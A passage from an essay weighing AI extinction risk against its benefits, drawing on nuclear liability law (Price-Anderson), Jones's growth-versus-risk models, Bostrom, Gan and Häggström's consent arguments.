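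The cap has since risen with the size of the pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and each of 95 reactors then contributes up to about $158 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including a 5% surcharge. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress decides whether to pay the rest, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the system to reactors licensed up to the end of 2065.

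Reactors below 100 megawatts, which include some of the newest designs, do not join the operators' pool. Their cap is still $560 million, and the government still pays whatever their private insurance does not cover, up to that amount.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The worst American accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. Cleaning up the plant cost another $973 million, but the Act covers only harm to the public. The NRC now requires separate insurance for cleaning up the site.

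In the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, three reactors released radiation. The damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) puts total costs at more than $200 billion. In the United States, liability for a three-reactor accident would be capped at a combined total of about $48 billion, roughly half of the public's losses at Fukushima.

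American plant owners have estimated that the worst accidents would cause from about $6 billion to $57 billion in economic costs outside the plant. The highest estimate is three and a half times the liability cap for a single reactor.

No American nuclear accident since 1957 has cost the public more than private insurance would cover. That is a good record, but 69 years is a short time for judging the chance of an accident that might happen once in thousands of years.

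### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects its decisions. Suppose an accident with probability p would cause a loss L. The expected loss to society is p × L. But if the company can pay only K, or the law requires it to pay only K, it acts as if the expected cost were:

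p × K

Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

A hypothetical plant shows both effects. It earns $4 million a year before any accident costs, and each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is therefore $5 million a year, more than the plant earns. A safety system costing $1 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. The operator's expected profit depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for:

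| Most the operator would pay (K) | Expected profit without the safety system | Expected profit with it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.9 million | $2.95 million |
| $15 billion | $2.5 million | $2.25 million |
| $50 billion | −$1 million | $0.5 million |

Society is better off if the operator buys the safety system and runs the plant, but the operator will do this only if it has to pay for more than $20 billion of the damage. If it owes less, it makes more money by running the plant without the system. Customers get the same electricity either way, so their payments can't show whether the plant has the system.

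Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because a company that must insure against the full loss pays for the risk through its premiums. A company wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, since part of the premium would go towards losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. However, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful the company is. If they can't, the company pays the same premium however careless it is, so it may take less care than without insurance.

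The theory has exceptions. A company close to bankruptcy may even spend too much on safety, because it would lose that money in an accident anyway. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can't happen if the precautions make accidents smaller but not less likely, as a containment building does.

The operators' pool weakens the incentive further. If an accident costs $1 billion more than the private insurance covers, the operator responsible pays about $10.5 million for each reactor it owns, the same rate as operators whose plants are running safely. But sharing the cost also gives operators a reason to press one another to be careful. The owner of a damaged plant also loses the plant, and the two newest American reactors cost about $35 billion to build. That is a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, though the owner's loss of the plant is the same however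 many people live nearby.

### How large the subsidy is

The simplest measure of the subsidy is the expected damage above the cap, p × (L − K). Published estimates differ roughly tenfold. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in a 1998 comment and arrived at about $2.3 million.

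Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives an average generating cost of $33.74 per megawatt-hour in 2024, or about $270 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Without adjusting for inflation, the lower estimate above is less than 1% of that annual cost, and the higher one is about 8%.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows p, the yearly chance per reactor of an accident that exceeds the cap. Damage would exceed the cap by about $40 billion in the worst of the plant owners' estimates, and also in a three-reactor accident that did $90 billion of damage. With an excess of that size, the subsidy is about $4 million per reactor a year if p is 1 in 10,000, and $40,000 if p is 1 in a million. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 5% over ten years. If that refers to all American reactors together, it comes to about 1 in 19,000 per reactor each year. Most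 of those accidents would presumably be more like Three Mile Island than Fukushima.

Estimates of the subsidy also depend on what would happen without the cap. If companies would otherwise pay in full, the subsidy equals the expected damage above the cap. But without the Act, a power company would go bankrupt long before it had paid $50 billion, and its victims would bear the rest. On that assumption, the subsidy to the power company is much smaller.

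Operators paid about $1.1 million for private insurance on a site with one reactor in 2025, and insurers later refund much of the premium if claims are low. For the operators' pool, the insurers charged $30,000 per reactor in 2019 to cover administration and the risk that some operators would fail to pay. The price of electricity therefore includes very little for an accident that costs billions, and nothing for damage beyond the cap.

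### A guarantee or a subsidy

Defenders of the Act say it made a useful industry possible and protected the public. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, points out that winning a lawsuit doesn't guarantee payment. Without the Act, the first victims to sue might take everything the company had and leave nothing for the others. In 2020 the American fund was bigger than the private funds of the next ten countries combined, and China required only $48 million. Nuclear plants have also replaced some coal-fired ones, whose owners don't pay for the harm from their air pollution either.

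Critics answer that the Act lets companies sell electricity for less than it costs society and gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over cleaner or safer rivals that don't need a cap. They can also ask why the industry won't accept liability for the full damage if it is as safe as it says.

Both sides have a point, because the Act affected companies differently. It probably increased what victims could collect from a small power company, but it reduced what a rich supplier such as General Electric stood to lose. The suppliers' reluctance suggests that the size of the worst loss mattered more to them than its expected cost. Nobody would sell the insurance, although electricity customers could easily have paid for it if the lower estimates of the subsidy are right.

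Investors still worry about liability for nuclear accidents. Japanese lenders' participation in a $40 billion American reactor project has stalled over fears that they might be liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

Nuclear power shows that a product can be profitable because its price leaves out the cost of its worst outcome. Nuclear power may well be worth the risk, but its sales are not evidence of that. The case for it has to rest on estimates of the danger and of the harm from other sources of power. Elected representatives decided that the public should bear the risk beyond the liability cap, and they have revisited the question several times since.

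### Where AI differs

Nuclear insurers in 1957 had no accident record to work from, and insurers of frontier AI are in much the same position today. But reactors stay in service for decades, so engineers have been able to study how each plant might fail. AI developers replace their models within months, and the safety record of one model may be of little use in judging the next.

The possible losses from AI are also much larger. A million deaths, officially valued at about $10 trillion, would be roughly 600 times the nuclear cap. A 1% chance of that each year is an expected loss of $100 billion a year, nearly as much as the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $100 million a year, which they could easily afford. Uncertainty about p means the nuclear subsidy could be anywhere from trivial to substantial, but for AI the same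 uncertainty could determine whether the business is worth having.

Nuclear operators also can't build or run a plant without a licence from the NRC, which inspects plants and can order changes, as it did after Fukushima. Shavell lists safety regulation among the remedies for weak liability, though he notes that it works only as well as the regulator's rules. Frontier AI developers need no comparable licence to train a model, so capping their liability without also requiring one would leave out the main safeguard that accompanies the nuclear cap.

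Lower courts disagree on whether victims can still win damages under state law from a licensed nuclear company that followed federal safety rules, and in May the Supreme Court declined to decide the question, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

Finally, the nuclear pool works because an accident at one plant should leave the owners of the others able to pay. A similar pool for AI would rely on a handful of developers, and a catastrophe large enough to need it might ruin all of them at once.

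## Charles Jones's model: how much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, built a model to find how high a risk of catastrophe the benefits of frontier AI could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) weighs faster growth against the possibility that AI kills everyone. A journal published the paper a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones wants to show which assumptions determine whether society should stop AI, and he doesn't claim to know the answer.

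### The value of a statistical life

To compare growth with deaths in a common unit, Jones uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money value that governments place on preventing one expected death. Suppose a crash barrier would lower the risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, preventing one death on average. If each driver would pay $100 for the barrier, together they would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million. Because each driver is valuing only a very small reduction in risk, the VSL is not the price any of them would put on their own life.

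Jones uses a round figure of $10 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

A 40-year-old American might live for another 40 years, so $10 million is $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption.

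### Growth against extinction

In the simplest version of the model, using AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c, and humanity has survived with probability S:

c = c₀ × e^(gT)

S = e^(−δT)

Let u(c) be a person's well-being in a year with consumption c, and let death count as zero. The best T is the one that makes S × u(c) as large as possible. Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being, where u′(c) is the gain from one more unit of consumption, but the expected loss from extinction is δ × u(c). It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens when:

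u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. The size of the population and the length of the future cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss by the same factor.

Jones sets g, the growth rate with AI, at 10%, five times the average American rate of the past 150 years. This is a deliberately generous assumption about AI. If δ, the yearly extinction risk, is 1%, a year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss worth 6%, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is worth 12% and society should stop at once. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the yearly risk is 1 in 60.

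Even at 1%, society should eventually stop, because as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The value of a year of life therefore rises from 6 towards 10, at a rate that depends on a number economists call γ.

### Why wealth stops being worth the gamble

γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Economists also call γ risk aversion, because people who would gain little from more money have little reason to gamble for it.

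With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, relative to today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a 2% yearly risk, the best number of years is zero in all three cases.

People with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for becoming 55 times richer. The reason is that log utility has no upper limit, so a big enough fortune can make up for almost any danger. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. If γ is 2 and today's average consumption counts as 1, the formula that fits Jones's figures is:

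u(c) = 7 − 1/c

The average American scores 6, and unlimited wealth could raise that only to 7, so nobody with these preferences would take a one-off risk of death above one in seven for any amount of money.

The result therefore depends heavily on γ, and the evidence favours higher values, which justify less risk. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value based on many studies. Jones finds log utility unappealing here because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption.

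### AI that lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. Everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year from other causes, and Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year after allowing for births. The model gives the highest extinction risk worth taking, so Jones doesn't have to guess how dangerous AI is:

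| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Halving the death rate, which would extend life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk by 24 points.

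In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Discounting and death together reduce the value of the future by 2% a year, so a life is worth 50 discounted years. If the death rate halves, the reduction is 1.5% a year and a life is worth about 67. A 25% risk of extinction would bring the expected value back to 50, so longer lives would justify a risk that high even if nobody became richer.

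This is the best argument in either model for taking a large risk, and it depends on medicine rather than on how much people will pay for AI. It also assumes the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If a safer version could bring the same cures ten years later, taking the risk would only bring them ten years sooner. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the danger can still be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause to the model, and in corrected code from August 2025, pausing is best under some assumptions.

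### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead assumes that AI is coming anyway and calculates what reducing that risk would be worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger will come in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10% of income a year might be reasonable, provided the money reduces the risk.

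Jones compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The response shows that a society can give up that much to avoid a fairly small chance of death, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with inputs drawn at random:

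| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without any spending | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5–20 |

The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year until the danger had passed. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their central values, for example, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP for a 1% risk and zero for a 0.1% risk.

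For these figures, Jones assumed that people care only about their own lives. When he gave some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4%.

An average of 8.1% would be about $2.3 trillion a year in the United States, nearly 20 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even 1% would be more than twice their revenue. But the average depends on ranges that Jones chose, and safety researchers might not be able to use such sums well. The finding that people have a selfish reason to pay for protection is more robust, since it holds under a wide range of assumptions. Jones adds that AI companies' decisions have "huge externalities" and that, without intervention, the outcome is almost certainly inefficient.

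### What today's benefits could offset

The same value of life gives a rough test of premise 4, the claim that the value of AI products outweighs the risk. The Stanford survey put the American consumer surplus at $172 billion a year. The United States has about 335 million people. The yearly risk of killing them all that this surplus would offset is:

$172 billion / (335 million × $10 million) = 0.005%

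That is about 1 in 19,000. With the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, it falls to about 1 in 28,000.

Most published estimates of the danger are much higher. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, ten times the risk that the measured surplus would offset. Offsetting a 10% chance of extinction over 20 years would require benefits of nearly $18 trillion a year, more than 60% of American output.

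The $172 billion omits AI's benefits to businesses and to people in other countries, though extinction would kill those people too. If the full benefit today were ten times the measured surplus, it would be roughly enough to justify the risk the median researcher estimates, so a defender who thinks the risk is that low has a reasonable case. But little of the measured surplus depends on building new models, which pose most of the danger.

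VSL is also meant for small risks. It works for a risk of 1 in 19,000, but multiplying it by a large probability understates the harm. With γ at 2, people would need a permanent rise in consumption of about 6.5% to accept a one-off 1% risk of death, close to the 6% that simple multiplication gives. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 60%, but their consumption would need to triple.

Anyone who puts the extinction risk at several per cent and still wants to go ahead must therefore rely on benefits that AI has yet to deliver, such as rapid growth and much longer lives. Customers have not yet paid for these benefits. Investors are paying for a share of AI's future profits, but share prices need not reflect the risk to anyone else.

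### Invented probabilities and fat tails

Jones calls his 1% and 2% risks "completely made up", but with log utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. His second model gives a limit on acceptable risk that readers can compare with their own estimates. It doesn't settle much either, because if γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, the limit is 4.9%, almost exactly the median researcher's estimate.

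In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) raises a deeper objection to this kind of calculation. He argues that we can never learn enough from data about disasters worse than any we have seen. An economist who is unsure how widely outcomes vary should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than a normal bell curve does, which statisticians call a fat tail. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the harm grows, so the expected harm has no limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

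Economists can get a finite answer by assuming a worst possible outcome, but that assumption then determines the answer. Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption and linked it to the value of life. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption and γ is 2, the limit is about 1% of today's consumption. He thought civilisation might be worth far more than the ordinary figure suggests, and also tried 1,000 years of consumption per person, which lowers the limit to 0.1%.

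Jones's model avoids infinite losses because its worst outcome is everyone dying, which he counts as the sum of the individual deaths. This assumption is reasonable, but it is the kind Weitzman had in mind. If losing civilisation were ten times as bad as that sum, today's measured surplus would offset a yearly risk of only about 1 in 190,000.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was more committed to the basic idea than to his particular mathematics. Both can be right, because the expected harm from AI need not be infinite for the result to depend mainly on an outcome that nobody has observed.

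### Rich and poor

People with different incomes should also disagree about how much risk to take. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth. The formula gives these limits on the yearly risk at which using AI is worthwhile at all:

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 2.5 | 4% |
| US average | 6 | 1.7% |
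| Twice the US average | 13 | 0.8% |

At a yearly risk of 1%, the richest of these three people would want AI to stop immediately and the other two would want it to continue. All three would face the same extinction risk, so somebody has to decide for all of them. Whether anyone may do so is a moral question outside the formula.

By this reasoning, wealthy AI executives should be among the most cautious people in the world. But in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the work, Jones raises the possibility that AI entrepreneurs tolerate more risk than the average person and so may be more willing to gamble. He also expects people in poor countries to accept more risk, since an extra thousand dollars means more to them. In his model, however, everyone gets the same growth. If the owners of AI kept most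 of the gains, poor people would bear the same risk for a much smaller reward.

### Future generations

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Many people would consider the 10% chance of extinction much worse, since it might also prevent all future generations from existing. Jones notes that this view could justify lower limits on risk.

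Jones can give future people more weight by discounting the future less. If γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite without lengthening lives, this lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. With no discounting, the acceptable risk falls to zero, because even infinite wealth would add only a finite benefit to each year of an endless future.

If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Future people would live longer too, and the low discount rate makes their extra years count almost fully. Discounting and death now reduce the value of future life by 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the total value of life rises elevenfold. At that point the model is a poor guide to policy, because it assumes that longer lifespans would persist indefinitely and that people could never get them by a safer route. Delaying AI by a few decades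 would matter relatively little to people who care about the distant future if it made extinction much less likely.

People who care only about themselves have more reason to hurry to deploy AGI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and found that selfish people should accept an even higher risk.

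### Bostrom's case for not waiting too long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, makes the fullest case for taking a risk to gain longer lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as others do.

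His first calculation is very simple. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

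Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk. He points out that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die at once, and he adjusts for this by giving later years less value. This adjustment lowers the limit in the simple calculation above only to about 93%.

The paper is more useful on timing. A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but in Bostrom's model 1 person in 40 dies each year before the launch. If the launch risk is 20% today, a one-year wait is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18%. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and also when it is very slow, because a long wait achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers will learn fastest once they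 have the real system to study.

An annual death rate of 2.5% makes waiting look more harmful than it is. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, less than 1% of the world's population dies each year. At that lower rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk to just over 19%. Most people alive today could wait a decade and still benefit.

Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work underground or handing it to the military. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

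In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic feared that people would quote the surgery metaphor and forget its assumptions. The reply was that considering only existing people is one part of a fuller moral view, and not necessarily the correct view.

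Even if Bostrom is right, his argument doesn't much support the market justification. He would reach the same conclusion if there were no demand for AI products, provided that superintelligence could cure ageing.

### What safety would cost customers

Customers' benefits matter more directly to the narrower question of how much service to give up for a given reduction in risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, researching safety and developing stronger models.

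The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They cover the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator wants to keep the risk in any month below a fixed limit without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival can't overtake.

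Under one policy that can achieve both, the company uses all its computing for safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing capacity has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan's central assumption. If that assumption is right, this policy lowers the chance to 2%, and another policy would lower it to 8% while customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

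Gan deliberately doesn't convert services and risk into a single unit, but a rough conversion at $10 million per life suggests how unequal they are. If the American consumer surplus stayed at $172 billion a year, 13% of five years' worth would be about $112 billion, the same value as reducing the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 30,000. If the services became 100 times as valuable, the equivalent reduction would be 1 in 300. In Gan's scenario, the chance of losing control of AI falls by 67 percentage points, though losing control might not kill everyone.

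The inputs are one group's judgements, and many experts would put the danger far below 75%. Gan finds the same limits on what a regulator can promise when the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, as long as the monthly limit on danger falls in proportion. The results are much more sensitive to how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If its productivity is less than 57% of the central assumption, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

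## Olle Häggström's taxi driver: risks imposed without consent

Calculations like Jones's treat humanity as one person deciding whether to gamble. In practice, a few companies make the decision, and people who never dealt with them share the danger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with her two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger politely declines.

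Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI did soon after the paper appeared. Both men mean well. The driver wants to save his passengers time, and Altman wants to give millions of people a useful product. But both would also risk harm far greater than the good they hope to do. In Altman's case, the harm is an AI taking control of the world from humans and perhaps killing them all.

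Altman's case differs from the taxi driver's in three ways. The passenger knows the chance of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a disaster. The stakes are higher with AI, where the benefit is a good product rather than five minutes and the risk is to eight billion lives rather than four. Finally, the driver asks permission, while Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

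Häggström is surely right about permission, but the higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the case for taking the risk, because the benefit grows along with the harm. The taxi ride makes the decision look easier than it is, because the passenger gains so little. If she has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens her life by about five months on average, some 42,000 times as long as the five minutes she would save. By the same crude reckoning, an AI model with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be worth the risk if it lengthened everyone's life by five months. A better chatbot won't do that, but a series of medical discoveries might.

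High stakes require more certainty about safety, even though a danger of unknown probability may be smaller than people fear. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but not if somebody wanted to point it at his head and pull the trigger. Häggström similarly wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

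He gives two cases in which people went ahead without that assurance. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, and the test took place in July 1945, but they wrote in their report that the question needed more work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks."

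Neither the bomb nor GPT-4 ended the world, but a good outcome doesn't prove that taking the risk was right. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge without reinforcing it, despite a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say that she acted wrongly.

### The Faust parameter

Häggström notes that no activity is free of risk, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one in a million chance is harder to dismiss, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

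In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

Häggström presents the 2% as the risk below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. Aaronson's original post is narrower, since the reward it describes is knowledge, such as a quantum theory of gravity. He later explained that the figure wasn't his estimate of the danger. When he did give an estimate, he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race was about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving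 humanity. ChatGPT's subscribers aren't paying for such knowledge or for humanity to be saved, so sales figures don't justify the risk, even for someone who shares Aaronson's tolerance for it.

A tolerance of 2% is also much less modest if it applies to each release separately. If Altman may take that risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and his rivals may take it with each new Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The chance of surviving n releases is then:

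0.98ⁿ

After 34 releases it is 50.3%, and after 35 it is 49.3%, so by then humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. Smaller risks accumulate in the same way:

| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 35 releases | Releases until survival is less likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 35 |
| 1% | 70% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 693 |

To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. If the whole industry released ten frontier models a year at that level of risk, it would reach that 2% in three and a half years.

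The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the risk from each release as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that all models built by present methods are lethal, and a 98% chance that none are. Then surviving the first release would show that the later ones were safe too, and the total risk over 35 releases would still be 2%. The true risk is probably somewhere between these two cases. Surviving earlier releases is some evidence that the danger was lower than people thought, but it is weaker evidence about a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

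### Could the winners pay the losers?

Premise 4 weighs the gains of people who buy AI against a risk to everyone. Economists often justify such comparisons with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

Kaldor's and Hicks's tests can give different results. Kaldor asked whether the winners could compensate the losers, which depends on the losers' willingness to accept (WTA). Hicks asked whether the losers could pay the winners to stop, which depends on the losers' willingness to pay (WTP). The motor factory's trade is worth $70,000 a year. It fails Kaldor's test because the town would want $100,000 in compensation, but it passes Hicks's because the town could offer only $40,000 to stop it.

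Willingness to pay gives rich people more influence because they have more money to offer. Suppose a wealthy customer would pay $2,000 for a better AI assistant, and 20 poor farmers would pay at most $50 each to avoid a risk of death that it creates. The assistant wins by $2,000 to at most $1,000, even if the farmers value their lives just as much as the customer values his. American agencies avoid part of this problem by using one value of a statistical life for everyone, whatever their income.

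WTP is also the wrong measure when somebody imposes a risk, because it treats the victims as buyers of their own safety. If people have a right not to be put in danger, a developer who wants to endanger them should have to offer a price they would accept. WTA measures that price. It is biased too, because a desperate person may accept very little.

Developers would have to compensate people for the risk of extinction beforehand, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in nearly $120 billion a year. If they gave it all away, each of the world's eight billion people would receive about $15. At the American figure of $10 million per life, that would compensate each person for a risk of about 1 in 670,000 a year, which is far lower than most published estimates of the danger.

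There may be no price at which people would accept larger risks. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, no amount of money would persuade an average American to take a one-off chance of death above one in seven. Some people would refuse much smaller risks at any price, perhaps because they have young children or think their lives are not for sale. If even one such person's demand is counted in full, the total compensation required is infinite and no benefit can match it. An economist could use the typical person's WTA instead, but that would mean overruling the people who refuse.

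The test also treats a loss to one person as acceptable whenever others gain enough. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose benefits to the whole country exceed the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all the harm but get only a small share of the benefits. The factory is acceptable under standard risk analysis, which adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Extinction, by contrast, would kill the customers and the executives too, so the unfairness lies mainly in who gets the benefits.

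### Consenting for other people

Another approach starts with people's rights. Hansson, drawing on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, points out that risks involve people who take them, run them or impose them on others. It makes a moral difference whether someone who wants to get rich gambles with his own life or somebody else's. Risking another person's life may require that person's permission, even when an equally deadly risk to oneself would not.

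Suppose the passenger in the taxi is late for a meeting and offers the driver $100 to jump the bridge. Her offer shows that she values the time and, if she understands the danger, that she accepts it for herself. But she can't accept it for the relatives riding with her, however much she pays. Likewise, a customer who subscribes to a frontier model can't accept its risks for the rest of humanity.

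Whether customers have consented even for themselves is doubtful. Consent to a risk normally means that a person could have avoided it by refusing. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by turning it down, but someone who turns down a ChatGPT subscription is as exposed to a catastrophe as someone who buys one. So buying a subscription may be sensible even for someone who would never have agreed to the danger.

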